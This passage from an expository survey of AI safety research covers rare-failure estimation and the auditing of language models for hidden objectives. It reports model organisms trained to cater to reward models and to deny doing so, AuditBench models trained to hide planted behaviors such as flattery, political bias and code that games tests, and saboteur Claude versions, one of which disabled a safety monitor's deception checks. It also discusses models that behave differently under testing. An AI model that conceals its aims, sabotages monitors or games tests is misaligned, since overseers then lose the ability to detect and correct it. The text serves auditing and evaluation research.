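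In most earlier studies, researchers inserted a possible cause themselves. They added a hint to an exam question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B, and tested whether the model's answer depended on it. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues presented CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline that finds unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations and looks for the part of the prompt that caused it.

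### How CHIVE finds a cause

The pipeline takes four steps.

1. Sample: the model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat, 30 times each.
2. Screen: another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags surprising behavior that appears in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behavior in a single response.
3. Investigate: an AI agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how the rate of the behavior changes. It does this 10 to 15 times, testing rival explanations as well as its favorite.
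4. Verify: a judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the pipeline discards weak cases.

One prompt asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. A function in the script, randomNum(max, min), multiplies max by a random number between 0 and 1, rounds down, and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma wrote that it is between 2 and 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not. The agent concluded that Gemma relies on what the names suggest instead of following the arithmetic.

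This is a behavioral description, since the experiments don't show what the network does with the names. It still gives a reason to expect the same mistake in other code with misleading names. Some of CHIVE's other findings would have been hard to guess. One model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", and it kept the comedy when the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted". Each investigation like this costs about two dollars.

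### Testing the activation tools

Each investigation records which edits changed the behavior and which didn't. Karvonen and colleagues turned these edits into claims that an edit would change the rate of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had moved it by at most 15. The false claims are plausible because each describes an edit that the investigating agent thought worth trying.

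A second agent, the predictor, read the original transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In three other conditions, it could make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations: an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder, or a sparse autoencoder with labeled features. The test used 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B. The scores below are AUC values for Gemma, so guessing would score 0.5.

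| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B and for different numbers of tool calls. Claude Fable 5 also searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

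The tools affected the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than 80% of these changes were toward "the edit has no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

The autoencoder's texts helped Opus in one case and misled it in another. In the first, a user had pasted in the output of a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code, and Gemma misread one expression in it as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. Opus had to estimate the probability that Gemma would give the same wrong explanation without the surrounding decompiler output. From the transcript alone, it estimated 0.25. The autoencoder's texts mentioned compiler optimization at every token of the explanation and never mentioned decompilers, which suggested a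 memorized association, and Opus correctly raised its estimate to 0.72. In the second case, Gemma had filled in a Twitch channel name, "xqc", that the user never gave, copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. xQc is a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's texts were about famous streamers, which led Opus away from the right answer.

The texts usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but not the connection between them. A judge model searched for explicit statements that one caused the other and found them for 3 (0.6%) of the 479 claims whose edit changed the behavior. Including the texts for every token, instead of only the tokens Opus had chosen, raised the rate to just 1.2%. This is not very surprising, because a text can help rebuild an activation without mentioning what the activation will cause.

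### What the comparison leaves open

The predictors could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions because editing the prompt would amount to running the experiment, and patching or steering activations would come close. The comparison is therefore not evidence against circuit analysis, which depends on interventions. Researchers used the GPT-2 circuit, for example, to find prompts on which the model made more mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may be inherently incomplete for causal claims, and that recovering the connection may require the weights or circuits. Alternatively, the activations may contain the information, and better tools could extract it.

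The choice of behaviors may also favor the transcript, since CHIVE keeps only behaviors that a change to the prompt can explain. Anyone who can make that change doesn't need a prediction. Activation tools would be most valuable where no clean edit to the prompt exists, such as when an investigator wants to know whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected an answer. Failure on the easier cases, where such an edit exists, is a bad sign for the harder ones, but the two might require different information.

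Tools that can't determine which explanation is right may still suggest explanations to test. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this helps much in explaining a specific behavior. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had supplied the hypothesis, including the one where Claude ignored a rigged calculator. They then described only the behavior to two older Claude models and had them guess the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the models' first three guesses at least 60% of the time. In the calculator case, it was always their first guess.

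Training on the results of prompt edits helped more than reading activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behavior, and it then predicted new ones about as well as the much more capable Opus 4.8 did from the transcript. To test whether Qwen was using private knowledge of itself, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same kind of data about Qwen, and Llama did just as well. Qwen's improvement therefore seems to have come from regularities in its behavior that another model could also learn.

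CHIVE can't help with failures that almost never occur. It excludes anything that appears in fewer than 30% of responses, because chance variation would make the effect of an edit hard to measure. Many of the failures that worry safety researchers are so rare that a test may not contain any examples.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer runs n tests and the model passes them all. If the tests are independent and the model fails each one with the same probability p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

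(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. A billion uses at that rate would produce about 300,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but a model with that failure rate would still pass all 10,000 tests about one time in 20. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses, the developer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

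Small failure rates matter because people use these models so much. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model receives a million queries a day and fails on one in a million, its developer should expect one failure a day on average. The chance of at least one failure on any given day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

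The rule also assumes that the tests and the later uses come from the same distribution. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind that the tests left out, and the model fails on all of them. A billion uses would then produce 10 million failures, more than 30 times the supposed upper bound from the 10,000 clean tests. Some models may be designed to behave differently in tests, in which case the assumption fails completely. Testers also count any failure they don't recognize as a pass.

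### Extrapolating from near misses

A record of passes and failures doesn't show how close the model came to failing. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests without any trick to get around its safety training. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Most of the requests that the model seemed to handle safely therefore had a small chance of producing a harmful answer.

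Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures that did not appear in a test. They use each query's elicitation probability, p(x), which is the probability that query x produces the behavior. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a large deployment will include more extreme queries than a small test. The method extrapolates how fast the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

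Each query gets a score that rises with its elicitation probability:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect that for high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score that only one query in n exceeds, they set S(ψ) = 1/n and solve:

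ψ = −(log n + b)/a

In terms of p, this means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4. If it keeps halving, one query in 10,000 will have a probability above 10⁻², and one in 100,000 will have a probability above 10⁻¹. The test would probably have shown no failures, but the forecast is that a deployment with 100,000 queries will include one that fails about a tenth of the time.

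To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a small sample of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a large set. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and across all sample sizes 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A low forecast is the more dangerous error because it makes the model look safer than it is.

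Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, because sampling enough full answers takes a lot of compute. A model can express the same dangerous information in many ways, so this probability understates the risk. A smaller experiment used sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The forecasts correctly predicted, 75% of the time, whether at least one query would produce harmful information in more than half of its answers.

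Angell and colleagues offer a cheaper way to measure the quantity that matters. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a steering direction to its activations, so that harmful answers become common, and then correct for having done so. If the original model writes answer x with probability p(x) and the version they sample from writes it with probability q(x), the estimate from k samples is

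(1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 if a judge model considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose harmful answers are 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, one in 10 instead of one in 10,000. In 500 samples there will be about 50 of them. Each counts as 0.001, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely have turned up none.

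This technique, importance sampling, matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires white-box access, but its result is still a behavioral description. It may miss a kind of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces. It also depends on the judge, and Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful answers that a judge doesn't recognize.

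They also found that these probabilities are very sensitive to wording. They had Grok-3 rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, but one rewrite raised it to 1.5 in a thousand. The test queries therefore have to resemble real ones in wording as well as in subject for a forecast to hold. When they did, estimates from 30% of the rewritten requests predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well.

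The method of Jones and colleagues rests on the same assumption, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. They also tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking larger ones would have been too expensive, while going from 10,000 tests to a billion uses spans five. They expect the method to extend that far, but a straight line through ten points is weak evidence about what happens so far beyond them. The method would also miss a model that fails only when it sees a particular phrase. Queries without the phrase might all have elicitation probabilities near zero, and their trend would not show that one query in a million has a probability near one.

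### Estimating failure rates from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, a research organization that works on the theory of AI safety, wants estimates that don't assume unseen behavior resembles seen behavior. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes the target as

E[C(M(x))] for x drawn from D

where M is the model, D is a distribution of inputs, and C is a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The result is the probability of a catastrophe on a random input. The detector may itself make mistakes, which the center treats as a separate problem.

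Suppose that the detector flags an output only if three conditions all hold, and that these conditions are known from the model's structure to be independent. If each holds for one input in a million, all three hold for one in 10¹⁸. Observing one such case by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, whereas estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about three million. Someone who knows the structure can therefore estimate the probability of an event that nobody has seen or is ever likely to see.

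The center calls such estimators "mechanistic", a word it admits it can't define formally. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives a working definition in which the estimator must never rely on the assumption that untried inputs will behave like the tried ones, either for the whole model or for any component. The center's example is a function of n bits. A rough argument from the function's structure suggests an average output of 0, but it returns 1 on all of the hundred inputs tried. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer 100/2ⁿ, counting 1 for each of the hundred tried inputs and keeping the structural estimate of 0 for the rest. With 20 bits, that is about 0.0001. This answer seems perverse for an ordinary function, but much less so for a model that might recognize those hundred inputs as a test and behave differently on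 others.

The explanation these estimators use may be as long as the network and just as hard for people to read, provided that an algorithm can use it. The center wants a complete explanation that only a program has to follow, whereas most of the circuit research described earlier aims for a partial one that a person can follow. Checking the parts separately isn't enough either. Winer observes that no single neuron can be deceptive, since deception would lie in how neurons interact, and therefore wants to break a model into simple pieces that can't coordinate with each other.

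### The Matching Sampling Principle

The center's main conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, is that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling. Let θ be the parameters of a network M, and let its input have two parts, a context c and a random part x. The principle holds that every type of network has an estimator G, and that every θ has an explanation π, no longer than θ up to a constant factor, such that for every error tolerance ε

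- G takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times
- its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output
- G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. The average of N random outputs has an expected squared error equal to the variance divided by N, which is ε² times the variance when N = 1/ε². G has to handle many contexts because, if it only had to estimate one number, the explanation could simply state that number. An explanation of limited length can't list the answers for a huge number of contexts, so it has to capture something about how the network works.

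The principle requires only that the estimator match sampling, because some functions have no structure to exploit. If the output depends on ten bits in an effectively random way, the estimator has to look up all 1,024 values, as with the table program for addition. The Alignment Research Center expects an estimator that matches sampling in such cases to do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. Someone also has to find the explanation, so a stronger version of the conjecture adds that an algorithm can build π alongside training, using about as much compute as training itself.

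### A result for random networks

The center's clearest success so far is with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) that aren't part of a transformer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the average output of an MLP with random weights without running it on any input.

A single neuron shows why this is possible. Suppose it has two inputs, each drawn independently from a standard bell curve, and weights 3 and 4. The weighted sum z also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the neuron outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. The chance that its output exceeds 20, four standard deviations above the mean of z, is about 1 in 32,000. We can calculate both numbers from the weights and the input distribution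 without running the neuron.

Later layers are harder, because the outputs of the first layer are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve. Wu and colleagues therefore track statistics called cumulants. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the covariances, and the rest describe how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm starts from the inputs and approximates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. The mean it computes for the last layer is the estimated average output. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate for wide networks, but takes longer.

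For a network of fixed depth and width n, they prove that their best algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², if ε is small enough. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², which is n times as long. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used the more common function from the example above. At width 256, with the same amount of compute, the error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller in networks with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

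The advantage was especially clear for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a network so that its average output became the probability of exceeding a threshold. With enough computing power for about 5,700 samples, sampling estimates probabilities below 1 in 5,700 less accurately than guessing zero does. The algorithm had a relative error under 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, which is 100 times lower. If none of the 5,700 samples had exceeded the threshold, the rule of three would have put the upper bound on the probability at only about 1 in 1,900.

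An estimate like this could also guide training. Ordinary training may never include an example of a rare catastrophe, so the model may never learn to avoid it. Training the model to lower the calculated probability of the catastrophe could reduce the risk without any examples. In a small demonstration, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one MLP to imitate another. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the guarantees hold only for random networks and the network being trained was no longer random.

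### How far this is from a language model

Training is the main obstacle. The proof shows that the error is small on average over random weights, but training does not select weights at random. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, and using information from the training process to identify the structure. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the result, calls an extension to trained networks essential for practical use. The center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that the problem is hard even for tiny networks. The contest, which will offer at least $100,000 in prizes, starts with random MLPs of eight hidden layers because existing methods break down as networks get deeper.

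Another difficulty is that no formula describes what people type into a chatbot, whereas an algorithm can carry the formula for a bell curve from layer to layer. Winer's list of what the Alignment Research Center still needs includes a way to handle such distributions and tools that detect structure as training adds it to the weights. Even with both, an estimate would apply only to the distribution it was computed for. The center hopes to deal with this by searching for the distribution on which the model is most likely to cause a catastrophe and training the model on it.

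Some methods already estimate the probability of rare events in small trained transformers, but with weaker foundations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the probability that a model ranks a particular token highest, using models with one, two and four layers. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. The method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If an activation has to pass six thresholds to produce the token, and a tenth of the activations that reach each threshold pass it, the probability is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. At each threshold, the program keeps the activations that passed, copies them, and shifts the copies slightly to look for activations that pass the next one.

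The program uses a distribution fitted to observed activations to estimate which activations are plausible. It therefore assumes that unseen activations resemble observed ones, and its estimate is off to the extent that the fit is wrong. An older method from the center's researchers recombines parts of observed activations as if they were independent, and it tends to overestimate rare probabilities. Parulekar and Liu found that their method was generally less biased, but the older one could score better when the evaluation heavily penalized underestimates. A developer worried about catastrophes may reasonably prefer an estimate that is too high.

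Neither method meets the Alignment Research Center's standard of reasoning only from structure, and the center itself has not yet met that standard even for much smaller trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* presents a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. One of them has 432 parameters, and the center would consider it a major research breakthrough if a mechanistic estimate for that model did as well as sampling.

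## Auditing for hidden objectives

Every method for estimating a failure rate needs a detector that recognizes the failure, so someone has to know what to look for. Auditors usually don't know this when they search for a hidden objective, which is an aim that a model acquired in training and doesn't reveal when asked.

An auditor can find a hidden objective in a weaker sense, by naming the model's aim, or in a stronger sense, by locating what implements it. Suppose a chatbot keeps adding chocolate to recipes that don't need it. An auditor who reports this has described a pattern of behavior. Suppose the chatbot also ends unrelated answers with movie recommendations, and the auditor works out that it does both because reward models, which score answers during training, supposedly favor them. The auditor has then named an aim. To locate what implements the aim, the auditor would have to identify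 the components responsible and show that changing them stops both behaviors.

Naming a model's aim is more useful than naming its pattern of behavior because the aim also helps predict what the model will do in new cases. A model with a fixed list of habits and a model that caters to reward models can give the same answers wherever the habits apply, just as the table program and the carrying program give the same answers below 100. Their answers differ once the second model learns of something else that reward models score highly.

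### The first blind auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a hidden objective in the variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that caters to reward models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused this model, describe how it acquired its objective. Its training data first included synthetic documents about a fictional scientific paper attributed to Oxford researchers. The paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models are supposed to share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and some are dangerous, such as a reluctance to advise people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

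The concealment follows from the objective. According to one of the invented preferences, reward models give extremely low scores to any answer acknowledging that flaws in this kind of training might affect a model's behavior. A model that caters to reward models should therefore deny that it does.

The other five preferences tested whether the model had learned an aim or only habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. When they trained the model on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers, it also began to act on preferences that this stage of training had left out. A version that only imitated high-scoring answers did not. Two models can therefore share many habits even if only one has anything like an aim behind those habits.

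Four human teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., *AuditBench*, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) reports that their tools included sparse autoencoders, and that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active. The autoencoder's training data had included the synthetic documents, which probably made the relevant features easier to find. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the interpretability tools used in earlier successful audits worked by helping auditors trace the odd behavior to the training data that caused it.

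This makes the result harder to count as evidence for white-box methods, because training data falls under what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. An auditor who finds a document describing the objective learns what someone taught the model, but not how the model computes anything.

Unusual prompts also exposed the objective. The original model revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples when it had to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and in 11.4% when it had to complete a text about "the assistant" in the third person. Neither method worked on the replication, because Sheshadri and colleagues had trained it not to confess. Before that training, when a user asked why it had given a figure both as 3.5% and as odds of 1:28, its answer cited biases in reward models. Afterwards, it answered that odds are a helpful way to express probabilities.

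The replication's activations still contained a clue, an autoencoder feature that was active when the model put a country's population in parentheses, used needless decimals, recommended a movie or urged people to vote. These habits have little in common except that they appear on the invented list, and the feature was also active on the synthetic documents. In the original Llama, however, it mostly responded to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who relied on its usual label would have missed the connection. Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team. If suppressing it had stopped the habits, that would have been stronger evidence that it implements the aim.

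### From human teams to agents

A team that knows the answer can't play again, and four teams are too few to compare tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the teams with an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won the same game only 13% of the time, and it tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the win rate to 42%.

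Ten independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success about 75% of the time. Repetition helps less than this figure implies, because an auditor who doesn't know the answer also has to recognize which attempt succeeded.

Interpretability tools and training-data search mattered most for winning the auditing game. In one investigation, interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often. The agent tested this by asking for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water, which confirmed the suspicion. Anthropic warns that it also used this game to develop the agent, so the agent's win rates may not represent its performance in other audits.

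Reading transcripts is sometimes enough to detect a hidden objective. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher, given two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, classified all five correctly. In one transcript, a user asked a saboteur to repair a crashing safety monitor, and the saboteur made the functions that look for deception return empty lists.

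The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Individual summaries had flagged the sabotage by the other two, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehavior. The benign models also looked suspicious enough that the researcher gave them a nonzero chance of being saboteurs, though below 50%. The game was fairly easy because none of the saboteurs had learned to hide from an audit.

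### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built AuditBench to find out which tools help an auditor across many models. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One version flatters every user, another favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third writes code that passes particular tests without solving the problem.

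Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behavior, 56 in total, by combining two ways of teaching the behavior with two ways of teaching concealment. Half the models learned the behavior from chat transcripts that demonstrate it, and half from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 displayed it. To teach concealment, the researchers collected conversations in which the model confessed and rewrote them without the confession. Some models learned only to imitate the rewritten versions, while others also learned to avoid the originals. Without concealment training, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained ones on about 9%. Training models to also avoid the originals reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, according to the researchers' blog post on the benchmark.

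The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set its instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one more tool. The agent audited each model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 audits. It ended each audit with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behavior.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. Success is easier than it may sound because the agent gets ten guesses and some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation.

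The most successful tools were black-box. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the auditor fixes the first words of the model's reply. These tools did not raise the success rate when the agent had to operate them itself. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second model writes many varied inputs, runs them all and gives the agent the results. With scaffolding, text completion raised the success rate to 58.0%, user sampling to 53.2% and prefilling to 51.6%.

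The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering, in which the auditor adds a direction to the model's activations. How much they helped depended on how the model had learned its behavior and how it had learned to conceal it.

| Behavior learned from | Concealment learned by | White-box tools, compared with chat alone | Scaffolded text completion |
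|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 46.9% against 40.2% | 86.6% |
| Documents | Contrast | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% |
| Transcripts | Imitation | About the same | Modest gain |
| Transcripts | Contrast | 3.8 points lower | Little or no gain |

The last row is the most worrying because nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone on those models, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

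Text completion, the best black-box tool, probably works so well on document-trained models because they were trained on documents about PRISM-4 and can continue one from its opening. It therefore succeeds much as the teams did in the first game, by recovering what was in the training data.

### Two cases, and evidence the agent could not use

In one set of models, the hidden behavior is skepticism toward AI regulation, which appears only when someone discusses specific legislation. On the document-trained model with imitation-based concealment, the agent found this behavior in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight using a sparse autoencoder. Features related to AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers showed the bias. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text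 completion, so it didn't need white-box access to find this behavior.

Another behavior, "contextual optimism", means giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treating everyone else normally. An auditor who never mentions Anthropic won't see it. Chat alone rarely exposed it, and none of the white-box tools helped. Scaffolded user sampling, which has the model write user messages, exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditing agent then sent similar messages itself and compared the replies with those to users from other AI companies.

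In both cases the agent used the tool to come up with a question, then got the answer by chatting. This second step often failed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem the tool-to-agent gap, and find that a tool may not improve the audit even when its output contains good evidence.

One reason is that agents didn't use the tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could prefill the model's response, they often chose opening words the model would probably have written anyway.

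Tools could also distract the agent. Steering a model toward honesty made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. The overall success rate fell to 22.3%, well below the rate with chat alone. Reports from Petri, an automated testing agent, had a similar but smaller effect, with a success rate of 30.9%. Agents that read these reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents that read them used their questions to check ideas from the reports.

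The hardest part was turning evidence into the right hypothesis. For the model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder identified a directly relevant feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and code. It made the same kind of mistake with black-box evidence. Petri's reports described one model as growing more enthusiastic as a conversation continued, which was the planted behavior, but the agent classified it as sycophancy.

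A stronger auditor might close some of this gap, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that a tool's packaging may matter less as agents improve. The results are still disappointing for white-box methods. The researchers had trained the models to resist black-box questioning but not to hide anything from interpretability tools, which should have given white-box tools an advantage. In the forum discussion of *AuditBench*, one commenter took this as meaningful evidence against using such tools for audits. Another agreed, but thought it counted more against the current tools than against using a model's internals in general. This seems right, partly because the five tools read or change what a model represents, and none of them traces a computation. AuditBench therefore doesn't test whether a mechanistic account would help.

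### Naming the aim from activations

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural-language autoencoders to audit the model from the first game, and this time examining its internals helped. Their auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it didn't know about the published game. To win, its report had to establish that the model knows its odd behaviors exploit documented biases of reward models, not just list the behaviors.

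Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with a natural-language autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the autoencoder's text described this as an example of known reward-model biases. Such descriptions were most common at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and some mentioned the Oxford study.

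The autoencoder's training data didn't include the synthetic documents, but both its halves started as copies of the model under investigation, which had learned from those documents, so the autoencoder inherited that knowledge. An auditor could also build an autoencoder from copies of a real model. The sparse autoencoder in this experiment, also trained only on generic data, found features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the biases as a group. In earlier work, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data and failed with one whose training data lacked the documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that sparse autoencoders may partly be a complicated way to search the training data.

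Natural-language autoencoders mainly helped agents connect a behavior they had already seen to the objective behind it, a step at which the AuditBench agent often failed. They did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the agents found.

The result is more limited than the win rates suggest. At least 85% of the audits still failed. When an autoencoder was trained on activations two-thirds of the way through the model, its output mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, because they found the old rules undervalued it. They finalized the new rules before grading all the runs, but the change favors the tool they were testing.

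When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they did well without the autoencoder, and adding it didn't help further. They did worse when they also had the data from later stages. They tended to assume that the problem had arisen in those stages and searched there, although the documents that revealed it were in the first.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The clearest advantage for white-box access comes from comparing a fine-tuned model with the original. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They took activations from the middle layer at each of the first five positions and averaged the differences. For position j,

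δⱼ = average of (h_ft,ⱼ − h_base,ⱼ)

where h_ft is the fine-tuned model's activation and h_base the original's. They then read δ in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes a model name the word an activation resembles, and they added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote answers.

Both methods revealed the topic of the fine-tuning. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training data containing only number sequences. Its δ produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and with δ added, a joke about a barista and a physicist began with a "cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on risky financial advice, similar to the one Kempf and colleagues studied through its outputs, δ produced "stocks" and "investments".

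An agent based on GPT-5 used these results to investigate 33 model organisms. With five chances to question the models, it identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, even with 50 chances. For detailed descriptions, the figures were 30% and 1%.

The result may say as much about the model organisms as about the method. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can predict the examples better by always representing something about baking, whatever text it is reading. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part of the original:

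h′ = P·h_base + (I − P)·h_ft, with P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

Here P projects an activation onto the direction of δ, and I − P keeps the rest unchanged. The change made all three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if δ is a bias that helps only on the training examples. The result for the third was unclear because replacing almost any part of its activations did some damage.

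Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces, even at one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones. In one model, it also weakened the false beliefs that the researchers were trying to implant. Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly trained models are unrealistic test cases, and they recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible.

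### More realistic model organisms

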